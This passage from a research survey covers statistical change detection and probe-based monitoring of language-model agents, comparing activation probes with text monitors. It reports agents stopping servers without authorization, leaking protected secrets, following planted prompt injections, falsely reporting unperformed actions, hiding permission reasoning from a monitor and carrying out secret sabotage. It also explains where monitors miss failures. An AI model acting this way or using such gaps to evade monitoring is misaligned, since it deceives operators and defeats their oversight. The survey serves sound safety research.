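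An alarm can also make the model redo part of its reasoning. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, tested this on a compressed model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their monitor scores overlapping windows of 64 tokens for signs of trouble such as uncertainty and repeated phrases. When the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold, the software deletes the latest stretch of reasoning and the model rewrites it under modified settings.

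With the monitor, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.73% to 56.40%, and the model used 5% more tokens. Going back at random points, though less often, gave 54.60%. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, accuracy was about the same with the monitor (16.60%) as without it (16.67%). Nobody labelled where the reasoning went wrong, so there is no change point from which to measure delay. In a smaller test on MATH-500, removing the monitor's reset at zero left accuracy unchanged at 56.2%.

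On real text, false alarms can be far more common than the textbook guarantee implies. Ettifouri and colleagues chose their thresholds by experiment so that about 5% of healthy traces raised an alarm, which required 11.4 on MATH-500 and 47.7 on Omni-MATH. If the windows were independent and the scores well calibrated, those thresholds would guarantee an ARL of about 90,000 windows and 5 × 10²⁰ windows, respectively. An average trace has only one or two hundred windows, so false alarms should have been very rare on MATH-500 and practically impossible on Omni-MATH. An operator who took the threshold from the formula would badly underestimate the false-alarm rate.

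### Monitors trained only on healthy runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) trains a monitor on healthy runs alone, which can be done even when recorded failures are scarce. At each step, the monitor reads 43 numbers describing the agent's output, uncertainty, and tool calls. A small network learns to predict the next step of a healthy run, and CUSUM adds up the prediction errors. Dubey sets the threshold from the highest total that each healthy run reaches, so the false-alarm limit applies to whole runs.

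In the study's most favorable result, the monitor detected 71% of failures with an average lead of 4.6 steps and raised false alarms in 4.4% of healthy runs. It comes from a simulator that generates the 43 numbers directly, with no language model involved. Dubey calls the simulation a study of mechanisms and bases no claim about deployment on it.

For a more realistic test, Dubey injected failures into the runs of real agents and treated the injection step as the change point. Detection varied widely across kinds of failure and sets of runs.

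| Injected failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors cascade | 17–100% |
| Agent abruptly leaves its goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor did well when the agent's behavior changed but poorly when only the content was wrong, because an agent that behaves as usual while working from a false document produces a stream that looks normal.

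Accumulation helped more the longer a run continued after the failure began. Over 1,002 runs with injected failures, Dubey compared the monitor with a detector that has no memory of earlier steps. The accumulating monitor detected 9 percentage points more of the failures in runs that lasted at most three steps after onset, 14 points more in runs that lasted four to eight, and 40 points more in longer runs.

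This dependence on time severely limited detection on AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another research group. The monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745. But with the threshold set for false alarms in 5% of healthy runs, it detected only 4.8% of the failures, no more than random flagging would. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the onset, before the monitor could collect enough evidence. Only 7% lasted nine steps or more, and the monitor detected 51% of those.

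The test closest to harmful behavior used 604 runs from ATBench, which labels runs as safe or unsafe. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and detected 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught about half of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information. The labels don't mark where the unsafe behavior started, so this test can't measure detection delay.

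Run length can inflate results like these. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, warn that failing runs tend to be longer than successful ones, and that much of the reported success in detecting failures requires no model. A monitor that scores a run by its highest total can benefit from this, because a longer run gives the total more chances to rise. A fair test should therefore include a baseline that uses only the number of steps.

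A monitor trained on healthy runs also depends heavily on which agents produced those runs. When Dubey calibrated one on agents built on a Qwen model and applied it to agents built on a Llama model doing the same tasks, it flagged 75% of the healthy Llama runs and its AUROC fell to 0.527. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. An operator would have to repeat the calibration whenever the model or its tools change.

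Failures that arose without injection were even harder to detect. Thirty runs at a more random sampling setting produced 11 failures, including three in which the agent made up a figure. The monitor caught one of those three. Even after Dubey recalibrated it for that setting, it flagged 36% of healthy runs.

Simple fixed checks did better on several of these problems. A check that the last step is neither empty nor a bare tool call caught all seven runs in which the agent quietly gave up. Another check compares each tool result with the formats the tool can return. It raised no alarm in 1,825 healthy runs, but it caught fewer than half of the corrupted tool results. Of its 218 alarms on injected failures, 215 came within one step of the onset, because a single mismatch is conclusive and the check doesn't need to accumulate evidence.

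### A stream of tasks under attack

A sequential monitor can also follow an agent from task to task. Singh (2026) tested this in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. The change point is the moment an attacker starts to interfere. Singh's main argument for continuing to monitor after a safety assessment is that an attacker can wait until the assessment has ended.

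For each task, the monitor receives a yes-or-no reading of whether the agent violated a security rule. It compares the violations so far with a reference rate and permanently stops the agent when the evidence of a higher rate is strong enough. Because the attacker's rate is unknown beforehand, the monitor averages the likelihood ratio over many possible rates.

Singh ran 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, with an attacker who knew the rule and could read the current total. The monitor stopped 45 of them and reduced the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81. A version designed for a single assumed rate allowed an average of 4.71. Neither version raised an alarm in 48 deployments without an attack.

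The reduction is partly due to the monitor stopping the agent, which carried out an average of 12.2 of the 24 tasks. The remaining 3.81 violations are hard to avoid with this design, because the monitor's only evidence is violations that have already happened. The monitor suits harms that an operator can tolerate a few times, such as small unauthorized payments, but not harms that are unacceptable even once, such as deleting a database.

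### How often the monitor looks

So far, delays have been counted in tokens, steps or tasks. To convert them to seconds, an operator needs to know how often the monitor takes a reading. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive the relationship for a monitor that looks at an agent every Δ seconds and sees nothing in between:

average delay = Δ/2 + Δ · ln(1/α) / D

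Here α is the false-alarm rate per look and D is the evidence per look in nats. The first term is the average wait for the next look after the change. The second is the number of looks Lorden's formula gives, multiplied by the time between them. Doubling the interval therefore doubles the whole delay. Nagaraj and Lee report that in their simulations, tightening the false-alarm limit lengthened the delay at a rate within 2% of the predicted Δ/D seconds per unit of ln(1/α). The simulations use a simple mathematical model of an agent with illustrative parameters, so they check the derivation but don't measure real agents.

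The worked example is a trading agent whose debt starts growing and will reach a limit in 20 seconds. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, gains 0.2 nats per check, and has a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 checks. Its average delay is 3.5 seconds. If it checked every 30 seconds, the same formula would give a delay of more than 17 minutes. Allowing 0.05 seconds to react, the longest interval between checks that meets the deadline on average is about 0.57 seconds.

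At ten looks per second, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 looks means a false alarm every 100 seconds. The operator could limit false alarms to one per day by raising the ARL to 864,000 looks. Because the delay depends only on the logarithm of the ARL, it would rise from 3.5 to 6.9 seconds, still well within the deadline.

The proportional rule assumes that every look provides the same amount of new evidence regardless of spacing, but readings taken close together overlap. Itkin's hallucination scores remained correlated over about 22 tokens, so reading them twice as often would not provide twice the evidence. Reading less often can also lose less evidence than the rule implies. A text monitor that reads a transcript every five steps can still read the skipped steps at its next look, so it loses little except the time spent waiting.

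### Memory measured in seconds

Some monitors also keep a running level that rises with each sign of trouble and decays over clock time with a fixed half-life. *Bistable by Construction* examines one such monitor, which tracks a coding agent's modelled "frustration". The level decays toward a baseline of 0.1 with a half-life of 150 seconds, and the alarm is on whenever the level is at least 0.7.

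The study replayed 20 recorded debugging runs and varied only the time between the agent's actions.

| Seconds between actions | Runs with an alarm (of 20) | Median number of alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 |

When the agent's actions are one second apart, the level hardly decays. Near the threshold, it loses about 0.003 per action, while signs of trouble add 0.015–0.036 on average, so the alarm comes on and stays on. When the same actions are 60 seconds apart, the level loses about 0.145 per action and almost never reaches the threshold. At no interval did the monitor reliably raise a few alarms at distinct moments.

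In five live runs with a small, fast model, the median time between actions was 1.53 seconds, short enough that this monitor's alarm would stay on almost constantly. The author later corrected the claim that this applies to autonomous coding in general. A production agent acted more slowly, and its shorter sessions gave the monitor too little evidence for the alarm to get stuck on.

CUSUM avoids the problem because it subtracts a fixed amount per observation instead of per second. On the errors in the same 20 runs, it raised alarms at the same actions whatever the interval. Another fix keeps the decaying level but raises an alarm only when the level rises past the threshold, and not again until the level has fallen below 0.5. This gave zero to three alarms per run in every condition.

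The study can't show that these alarms came at the right moment, because the runs have no labelled change point. Labelling the runs by hand may not solve this, because in the author's earlier work three trained annotators agreed only slightly better than chance on when someone should interrupt the agent.

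## Forecasting an agent's forbidden action from its text and its activations

Three studies from October 2026 test how far ahead a monitor can forecast an agent's forbidden action, using agents that break a known rule at a known step. They count back from the forbidden action because nobody labelled the moment at which each agent committed to it, so they show how a monitor's accuracy changes with distance from the act but don't give a detection delay. A fourth study compares probes with strong language-model monitors on sabotage that has already begun.

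### Agents that break a known rule

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, which determines whether an action is authorized. In one task, an agent has to bring a company's cloud bill below $5,000 a month, and stopping one cluster of servers would be enough. In the unauthorized version, the cluster's record shows that another team has reserved it and reads "stop allowed: no". The tools are mock-ups that don't enforce the rule, so the agent can stop the cluster anyway. In one run, an agent read the entry at step 4 and stopped the cluster at step 6, after noting in its chain of thought that it needed permission. The study covers 24 such task templates and four open-weight models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. After reading the decisive fact, the models broke the rule in 2–13% of fresh runs.

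In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Leonidas Raghav studied agents under pressure from a peer agent. The target agent reads a file containing a secret, such as a deployment token, that its operator has told it never to share. The peer openly asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the target often refuses several times before giving in. A call to the model counts as a leak if its output contains the exact secret, so the labels need no judge. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, leaked in 66 of the 152 development episodes with such a peer.

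Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, studied prompt injections, the hidden instructions that attackers use in AgentDojo. They replayed episodes up to the step where the agent first reads the injection, then reran each one four or eight times from that point. Even from the same state, the agent followed the attacker's instruction in some reruns and ignored it in others.

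Each study trained a simple text classifier, based on weighted word counts, on the same labels as its probe. Each also computed the AUROC within groups of similar cases. Fayyazi and colleagues compared runs of the same model and task template, Raghav compared calls from the same scenario and round, and Jia and colleagues, in their strictest test, compared reruns from the same state. These comparisons give little advantage to a monitor that only recognizes risky tasks.

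### Before the outcome is settled

The two versions of a task in Fayyazi and colleagues' benchmark give an agent the same text until it reads the decisive fact, so no monitor can distinguish them before then. On violations that agents committed before reading the fact, AUROCs were 0.48–0.51, as expected. The table shows results from the point where the agent reads the fact. The zero-shot monitor is Qwen3.8-27B, which reads the history and the agent's reasoning.

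| Moment of reading | Probe | Trained text classifier | Zero-shot monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Two actions before the violation | 0.660 | 0.714 | – |
| One action before the violation | 0.756 | 0.778 | – |
| Just before the tool call, against other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Just before the tool call, against the same action when authorized | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
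| Just before the tool call, against both | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

Right after the fact appears, before the agent has written anything about it, the probe outperforms both text monitors. The zero-shot monitor scored only about a third of these cases, and on the cases both scored, the probe led by 0.065. This lead is statistically reliable over 9,287 episodes, but the probe's AUROC of 0.580 is close to guessing. Much of the signal comes from violations that were about to happen. The probe reached 0.73 when the violation was the agent's next action, compared with 0.76 for the zero-shot monitor, but only 0.55 when the violation came later and a warning would have been more useful.

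Forecasts over a whole episode were no better in Raghav's experiment. He trained a separate probe for each of four questions and applied it at the last token of the model's input, before the call had generated anything. These are the AUROCs on development episodes, in scenarios held out from training:

| Question | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Will this episode ever leak? | 0.53 | 0.61 |
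| Will it leak in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Will the next call leak? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will this call leak? | 0.96 | 0.91 |

For Qwen3-32B, the whole-episode result is indistinguishable from guessing. Neither the activation probe nor Jev, a commercial model used as a zero-shot text monitor, was consistently better at forecasting a leak in the current or next round. Under a slightly different definition of a leak, Jev scored 0.66 and the probe 0.57 on development episodes, while on test episodes Jev scored 0.64 and the probe 0.68.

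A low score far from the act doesn't necessarily mean that the monitor is poor, because the outcome may still be open. Jia and colleagues measured how open it is. For each state s in which an agent has just read an injection, let p(s) be the probability that it goes on to follow the injection, and let ȳ be the average over all states. The share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed at that point is

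V = Var[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ)

V is 1 if the state fully determines the outcome and 0 if all states lead to compliance equally often. When V is 0, nothing in the text or activations at that point can predict which runs will comply.

Across four groups of tasks, V was 0.91 for Qwen3-8B without reasoning and 0.62 with reasoning. A control run on the banking tasks showed that the two modes' different sampling settings don't explain the drop. A V of 0.62 means that over a third of the variation in outcomes arose after the agent had read the injection, so no monitor run at that moment could have predicted that variation.

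This share depends on the task, the attack and the model. With reasoning on, V was only 0.35 on travel tasks. On banking tasks, it stayed at 0.88 when the injection was an open command to ignore all previous instructions, but was 0.66 when the injection was disguised as a message from the user. Jia and colleagues suggest that the disguised version gives the agent more to consider. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, V was 0.25 with or without reasoning. To find out whether early forecasts are possible, an operator would have to measure V for their own agent, which only requires rerunning it.

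Monitors also predicted the forbidden action less accurately than the agent's state allowed. Just after the agent read the injection, probes and word-count classifiers trained on other users' tasks had AUROCs of 0.64–0.80, whereas the best possible predictor from each state would have reached 0.83–0.99.

### While the agent reasons and plans

Jia and colleagues tracked the decision as it formed by cutting the agent's reasoning at several points and sampling four continuations from each, much as Wang and Zhu did with mathematics problems. They used only states whose reruns had disagreed. On the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning determined 36% of the variance left open at the injection, the first half determined 55%, and the first 70% determined 62%. Including what was already fixed at the start, the determined share of the variance in the outcome rose from 66% to 78%, 84% and 87%.

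The growth was less steady for Qwen3-14B, where the share determined by the reasoning hardly changed between 30% and 50% and then doubled by 70%. These are averages over 32–39 states per setting, so they can't show whether a single run commits suddenly or gradually.

The same continuations give a ceiling for any monitor that reads the same text. At 30% of the reasoning on banking tasks, the best possible ranking of reruns from the same state had an AUROC of about 0.78. Two weaker zero-shot monitors, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4-flash without reasoning, scored 0.50 and 0.53. Both plainly misread some runs. Halfway through the reasoning, they gave low scores to nine runs that complied in every continuation, seven of which openly discussed the injection. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek with reasoning came much closer to the ceiling, and fell reliably short of it in only 3 of 18 comparisons. Text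 monitors can therefore differ greatly in how early they recognize a decision, even with the same text and prompt.

A live monitor has to measure progress in tokens instead. On tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where the median reasoning was 834 tokens long, the strong monitors reached an AUROC of 0.77–0.78 after 256 tokens. On banking tasks, where the median was 1,432 tokens, they were barely better than guessing after 512 tokens and reached 0.81–0.82 after 1,024, so the useful warning came in roughly the last 400 tokens before the call.

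Activations did not provide an earlier warning. Before running the experiment, Jia and colleagues predicted that probes would beat text monitors in the first 20% of the reasoning. In all five settings, the difference between the probe and the word-count classifier was between −0.07 and +0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their probes were linear and averaged the activations over all the reasoning so far. Boppana and colleagues needed an attention probe to predict exam answers early, so a better probe might still improve on these results.

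Text even had a small lead during this phase in Fayyazi and colleagues' study. The trained text classifier beat the probe by 0.05 two actions before the violation and by a statistically unreliable 0.02 one action before. These two results come from different groups of runs, because only 79% of violating agents took at least one action other than reading between the decisive fact and the violation, and only half took two or more. Still, the results suggest that an agent working toward a forbidden action leaves signs in its text that let a trained classifier predict the violation as well as a probe can.

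A few decisions leave no such signs. In one of Jia and colleagues' banking runs, the injection contained an instruction to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had only remarked that the user's message was unclear, without mentioning the password or the injected text. It then changed the password in that run and in all four continuations. All six prompted text monitors scored this reasoning near zero.

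A "lookahead" monitor, which samples continuations from the agent and has a second model judge the tool calls in them, did catch it. With GPT-5 as the judge, this monitor never fell reliably below the ceiling, even though the judge was not told which instruction the attacker had planted. The monitor runs a copy of the agent, and Gao's proposition about activations and text suggests that an ideal reader may have to do the same.

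### Just before the act

Forecasting becomes far easier once the agent has finished reasoning and is about to write the tool call. Fayyazi and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.941 on 43,210 actions, of which 3,079 were violations. Its threshold was set in advance to flag 10% of authorized critical actions. At that threshold, it caught 84–98% of violations, depending on the model, and flagged 7–14% of authorized critical actions.

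By then, the text monitors were just as good as the probe overall. Across all comparisons, the zero-shot monitor was slightly better than the probe and the trained text classifier was slightly worse. The probe was clearly better at distinguishing violations from an agent's other actions, but the text monitors were better at distinguishing a violation from the same action with permission, probably because the permission is written in the context, where they can read it.

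The forecast was also accurate in Raghav's experiment. He fixed the probe for Qwen3-32B on development episodes and scored it once on new test episodes from the same scenarios. It picked out the leaking call with an AUROC of 0.98. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) at a threshold set to flag 5% of calls in episodes where the peer never asked for the secret, and it flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the target refused throughout. Jev caught 10 of the 38 (26%) with its threshold set to flag 4.8% of those harmless calls. The false-alarm rate per episode is much higher than the rate per call.

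Activations explain little of that difference. A word-count classifier trained on the same calls as the probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the test episodes, 0.02 below the probe, and that gap could be due to chance. When both flagged the same share of calls, the classifier caught fewer leaks, so the probe may have some advantage at the threshold an operator would use.

On gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers, Raghav tested a probe that reads the reasoning tokens. It scored 0.91 on test episodes and caught 14 of 26 leaking calls while flagging 2.4% of calls in refusing episodes. The score and the catch rate are uncertain because there were only 26 leaks. On development episodes, Jev's AUROC on this model was 0.40, so it tended to rank leaking calls below harmless ones from the same scenario and round. When the monitors read the same reasoning as the probe, Jev reached 0.60 and GPT-5-nano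 0.36, compared with 0.93 for the probe. These results don't show that a stronger text monitor would have failed, because Jia and colleagues found large differences between weak and strong monitors.

Raghav's probe also flags disclosures that the rules allow. When he replayed the leaking calls with a rule that permitted sharing, the typical score did not change. He then ran new Qwen3-32B episodes in which the operator allowed the target to share the value. Immediately after the target read the file, the probe flagged 97–100% of permitted disclosures and 98% of forbidden ones. At other times, it flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and, when the peer asked for the value at once, 33% of permitted ones. The probe therefore forecasts an imminent disclosure, but is much less informative about whether the disclosure breaks a rule.

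The training data may explain this. Raghav's probe was trained without any examples of permitted disclosures. Fayyazi and colleagues included authorized versions of each critical action among their harmless examples, so their probe had to learn more than the type of action. An operator whose agents perform both permitted and forbidden versions of an action would need to train the probe on examples of both. Otherwise, the probe would flag a lot of legitimate work, and the operator would end up stopping it.

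Even a perfect forecast at this point leaves little lead time, because the agent only has to write the call and the software only has to execute it. The forecast was much weaker one call earlier. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe then mostly detected that the target was about to read the protected file, which was usually the step before the leak.

### When the agent hides its reasoning

Probes might be most useful when an agent keeps its plans out of its text. Fayyazi and colleagues tested this by telling agents that a monitor flags any reasoning about permissions and that they should reason only about concrete technical steps. The main result concerns the false report that often follows a violation, rather than the violation itself.

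Some agents took an unauthorized action and then asked for permission as if they hadn't acted yet. When the request was refused, they reported that they had been unable to carry it out. In 1,081 fresh violations by three of the models, 70% of the reports that followed a belated request were false, compared with 8% of the others. The monitors had to forecast, just before the agent wrote its report, whether the report would be false.

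| AUROC for a false report | Probe | Trained text classifier | Zero-shot monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
| Told to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

The probe beat the zero-shot monitor by 0.157 under pressure, in a comparison that Fayyazi and colleagues had planned in advance. The monitor's accuracy hardly changed, so the gap came from the probe doing better under pressure rather than from the agent hiding something from the monitor. The probe's lead over the trained text classifier (0.03) was within the margin of error. An ensemble of probes led the classifier by 0.09 on three of the models, but this comparison was not planned in advance and included only 32 false reports.

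The forecast also depended heavily on the belated requests. False reports without a belated request were hardly predictable from activations (0.56), so much of the warning coincided with an event already visible in the transcript.

Under this pressure, the probe no longer had an advantage just before the tool call, when the zero-shot monitor flagged 96% of violations and the probe flagged 85%. Their false-alarm rates were similar for three of the four models, and the monitor's was lower for the fourth. Even when an agent leaves permissions out of its reasoning, the transcript still contains the policy, the fact that makes the action forbidden, and the agent's earlier actions.

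### Sabotage that has already begun

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organization FAR.AI, used stronger monitors and much larger agents. The researchers gave agents an ordinary task in two sets of test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, and in some runs added secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each tool call, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" to the transcript. They then ran the probe on the model's activations once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and used the difference between the two results as the score.

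They trained the probes on more than 150,000 transcripts labelled by whether the assistant knowingly says something false. Most are short conversations, and none are runs from the two test environments. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving with more data when they reached the full training set.

The best probes had slightly higher AUROCs than the strongest text monitors, at 0.987 versus 0.977 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 versus 0.976 on BashArena. The gap could be much larger at a false-alarm rate of 1% per step. At that rate, on agents built on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25–28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model. AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including many that no operator would accept, so a difference this large at 1% can have little effect on it. The 1% thresholds were set on the same data used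 for the results, so they might not hold on new runs.

The text monitors also had less information than the probes. They read the agent's actions and tool results but not its reasoning or system prompt, while the probes read the activations of a model that had processed its secret instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out the reasoning because they expect future models' reasoning to become less informative. But the result doesn't show that the probes would beat a monitor that can read the agent's reasoning.

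This study measures whether sabotage is detected, but not how quickly. Each score comes after the tool call and its result, so an alarm at the first sabotage step is too late to prevent that step. Every step from the first sabotage step to the end of the run counts as a positive case, and the results don't distinguish early steps from late ones. In one published example, the score crosses the threshold at the first sabotage step, but the study doesn't report the distribution of delays across runs.

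Higher recall can shorten the delay, but by how much depends on which steps the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor has an independent 60% chance of catching each sabotage step. In a run with many such steps, it would miss an average of 0.67 before its first alarm, and raising the chance to 85% would reduce this to 0.18. But if the additional detections all came after the monitor's first alarm, the delay wouldn't change.

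### Labels, activations and the moment of reading

Raghav's comparison allows the clearest estimate of how much training labels and activations each contribute, because all three monitors scored the same calls. The table gives the AUROC for the leaking call, using each model's last-prompt probe.

| Episodes | Zero-shot monitor | Trained word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, test | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
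| Qwen3-32B, development | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-20b, development | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The trained text classifier closes roughly 85–90% of the gap between the zero-shot monitor and the probe. Activations add the rest, at most 0.05. The split is approximate because the two text monitors differ in more than training. One is a general language model with an untuned prompt, and the other only counts words.

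Labels helped much less in Fayyazi and colleagues' study. Just before the tool call, their zero-shot monitor did about as well as the trained classifier, probably because the agents had usually discussed their plan and the relevant rule in writing, so a capable monitor needed no examples. Raghav's Qwen3-32B agent wrote no reasoning, and his gpt-oss-20b agent almost never mentioned the secret in its reasoning before leaking it. With these agents, a zero-shot monitor had to guess the next move from the conversation, while a classifier could learn from labelled examples what usually came before a leak.

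A probe also needs labeled training data, and a probe trained on one kind of violation does not always detect another. When Fayyazi and colleagues applied their probe to prompt injections against gpt-oss-20b without retraining it, it flagged 7% of the calls that followed an attacker's instructions. After they retrained it on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it flagged 89% in held-out tests, at a 10% false-alarm rate on harmless calls. Leaving one family of rules out of the original training lowered the average AUROC for distinguishing forbidden from authorized actions from 0.90 to 0.81. For rules about budgets and service limits, it fell from 0.97 to 0.64.

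When text and activation classifiers had the same labels, the largest advantage for activations in forecasting a forbidden action was 0.07. This was when Fayyazi and colleagues' probe had to distinguish violations from other actions just before the call. At other moments, activations had a smaller advantage or none, or text did better. We can't tell how much of the 25–28 points in Hollinsworth and colleagues' study came from using activations, because they didn't train a text classifier on the same examples and gave the text monitors less context.

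In one case from that study, the transcript can't settle the question, because two fine-tuned versions of a model deny having the same hidden goal and only one is telling the truth. With the chain of thought removed, a probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. Gao's proposition assumes one fixed model, so it doesn't apply here. However, the test involved claims about a goal, not forecasts of an action. Over all eight fine-tuned models in the test, the probability that the model itself assigned to admitting a lie worked about as well as the probe.

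The timing of a monitor's reading mattered more than whether it read text or activations. Reading one call closer to the leak raised the AUROC of Raghav's probe for Qwen3-32B from 0.75 to 0.96. Reading at the end of the reasoning just before the violation, rather than one action before the violation, raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.99 for Fayyazi and colleagues' probe and from 0.78 to 0.92 for their text classifier. An experiment that lets a probe read one step later than the text monitor could therefore show an AUROC gap of 0.2 even if activations add nothing.

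## Tests of whether an early alarm responds to the decision or to the situation

Suppose a user asks an agent for the date of their next yoga class. The agent opens the calendar, where an attacker has planted an instruction to delete a file, and a monitor immediately raises an alarm. If the agent deletes the file a few steps later, the alarm will look like an early warning of that decision, even though the monitor may have responded only to the attack. In that case, it would have raised the same alarm if the agent had ignored the instruction and given the date.

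*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) uses "exposure" to mean that the agent has read injected text, and "commitment" to mean that the agent then generates the unsafe action itself. An alarm triggered by exposure alone is a false alarm, even if the agent then takes the unsafe action. Testing the monitor only on attacked agents that comply and on agents that weren't attacked can't reveal this problem, because each run contains either both exposure and commitment or neither.

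### Two changes in one stream

Exposure does change what a monitor sees, which is why a detector can mistake it for the decision. Statisticians have studied this problem outside AI. Chen, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change*, consider a stream that may undergo either a bad change or a confusing one that the operator doesn't care about. An alarm after a confusing change counts as false, and the average time to a false alarm must be at least γ both with no change and with a confusing one. The lower bound on the delay then becomes

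ln γ / min{ D(f_B‖f₀), D(f_B‖f_C) }

where f₀, f_B and f_C are the distributions before any change, after a bad change and after a confusing change. The delay depends on whichever of the two harmless conditions looks more like the bad one.

In an invented example, a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 on ordinary tokens, 1.5 after the agent reads an attack, and 2 after it decides to comply. Scores after the decision provide 2 nats of evidence per token when compared with ordinary tokens, so the simple formula gives a delay of about 5 tokens at an ARL of 10,000. But a CUSUM built on that comparison also rises by an average of 1 nat per token once the agent has read an attack, so it would raise an alarm about 9 tokens later even if the agent ignored the attack. When the comparison is with agents that have read an attack but not decided to comply, the decision provides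 only 0.125 nats per token, and the delay is about 74 tokens.

In this example, a single CUSUM that compares committed agents with exposed ones would work. It can fail when ordinary tokens resemble the bad condition more than they resemble the confusing one, because the total climbs before any change occurs. For such cases, Chen and colleagues run two totals side by side, one for evidence of any change and one for evidence that the change is bad. The second resets whenever the first falls to zero, and the alarm requires both to cross their thresholds.

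Their model allows only one change per stream, whereas an agent under attack is exposed first and may commit later. Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, allow both changes in either order. Their example is a motor bearing whose vibrations change both when the load changes and when the bearing fails. In their simulations, a two-stage method that detects the load change first and then looks for a fault was slower than their own rule when the limit on false alarms was strict, because mistakes in the first stage carry over to the second. An operator who first detects injected text and then looks for compliance could have the same problem.

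### Perfect separation of constructed examples

Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-state probes read the situation, not the action*, tested whether a probe that works on constructed examples also warns of real misbehavior. They found a direction in the model's activations that perfectly separated two constructed sets of examples (AUROC 1.000). They then used it as a probe on contexts in which the model went on to act unsafely. According to Sinha, the probe fired on none of 143 audited contexts taken just before the model's turn, and on none of 342 cases in a second test.

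If the 143 contexts were independent, a probe with a recall above about 2% would probably have fired at least once. The perfect AUROC therefore reflected some difference between the constructed sets that was missing or much weaker when the model was about to misbehave, so a delay measured on the constructed examples would have been meaningless. Activations did have some predictive value, since the best probe for future behavior reached an AUROC of 0.801.

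### Training on exposed agents only

Sinha argues that results like this may come from the choice of training examples. To test this, he ran Qwen2.5-7B on 280 cases based on AgentDojo's office tasks, including the yoga-class example, in which Qwen did try to delete the file. Forty cases contained no attack. In the other 240, Qwen ignored the injection 99 times and called one of the attacker's tools 141 times.

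Sinha first trained a standard probe, with the 141 unsafe cases as positives and everything else as negatives. The probe flagged all 141 before the unsafe call, but it also flagged all 99 attacked cases in which Qwen stayed safe and 18 of the 40 clean cases. It ranked every attacked-but-safe case above every clean one, but predicted poorly which attacks would succeed.

He then trained monitors on the attacked cases alone, so exposure could no longer distinguish positives from negatives. The table gives AUROCs for predicting the unsafe call from the two steps before it, among attacked cases only. The last column is for user tasks that were not in the monitors' training data.

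| Monitor | Negatives in training | AUROC | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe (distance to class averages) | All other cases | 0.672 | – |
| Simple probe (distance to class averages) | Attacked but safe | 0.763 | 0.747 |
| Logistic probe | Attacked but safe | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Weighted word counts | Attacked but safe | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| Qwen forecasting its own behavior | None (zero-shot) | 0.615 | – |

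Changing the negatives raised the simple probe's AUROC by 0.09, and switching to a logistic probe added another 0.09. A trained text classifier did as well as the logistic probe, so the signal was also present in the text. Qwen's own zero-shot forecast of compliance was poor, even though it recognized the injections almost perfectly (0.985). An operator who validated such a text monitor on attacked and clean cases would therefore overestimate how well it predicts compliance.

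The same method worked on two other 7-billion-parameter models, with AUROCs of 0.896 for Mistral and 0.912 for OLMo-2. With the usual training, the OLMo-2 probe learned both exposure and commitment. The Mistral probe predicted unsafe calls fairly well (0.835) but tended to score attacked-but-safe cases below clean ones (0.282), probably because 313 of its 353 negatives were attacked cases. An operator therefore can't tell what a probe has learned without testing for both exposure and commitment.

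Sinha's explanation of the negative result is plausible but unproven, because he did not test it on Fomin and colleagues' data. The two probes also failed in opposite ways, since his conventionally trained probe flagged every attacked case and theirs missed every unsafe one.

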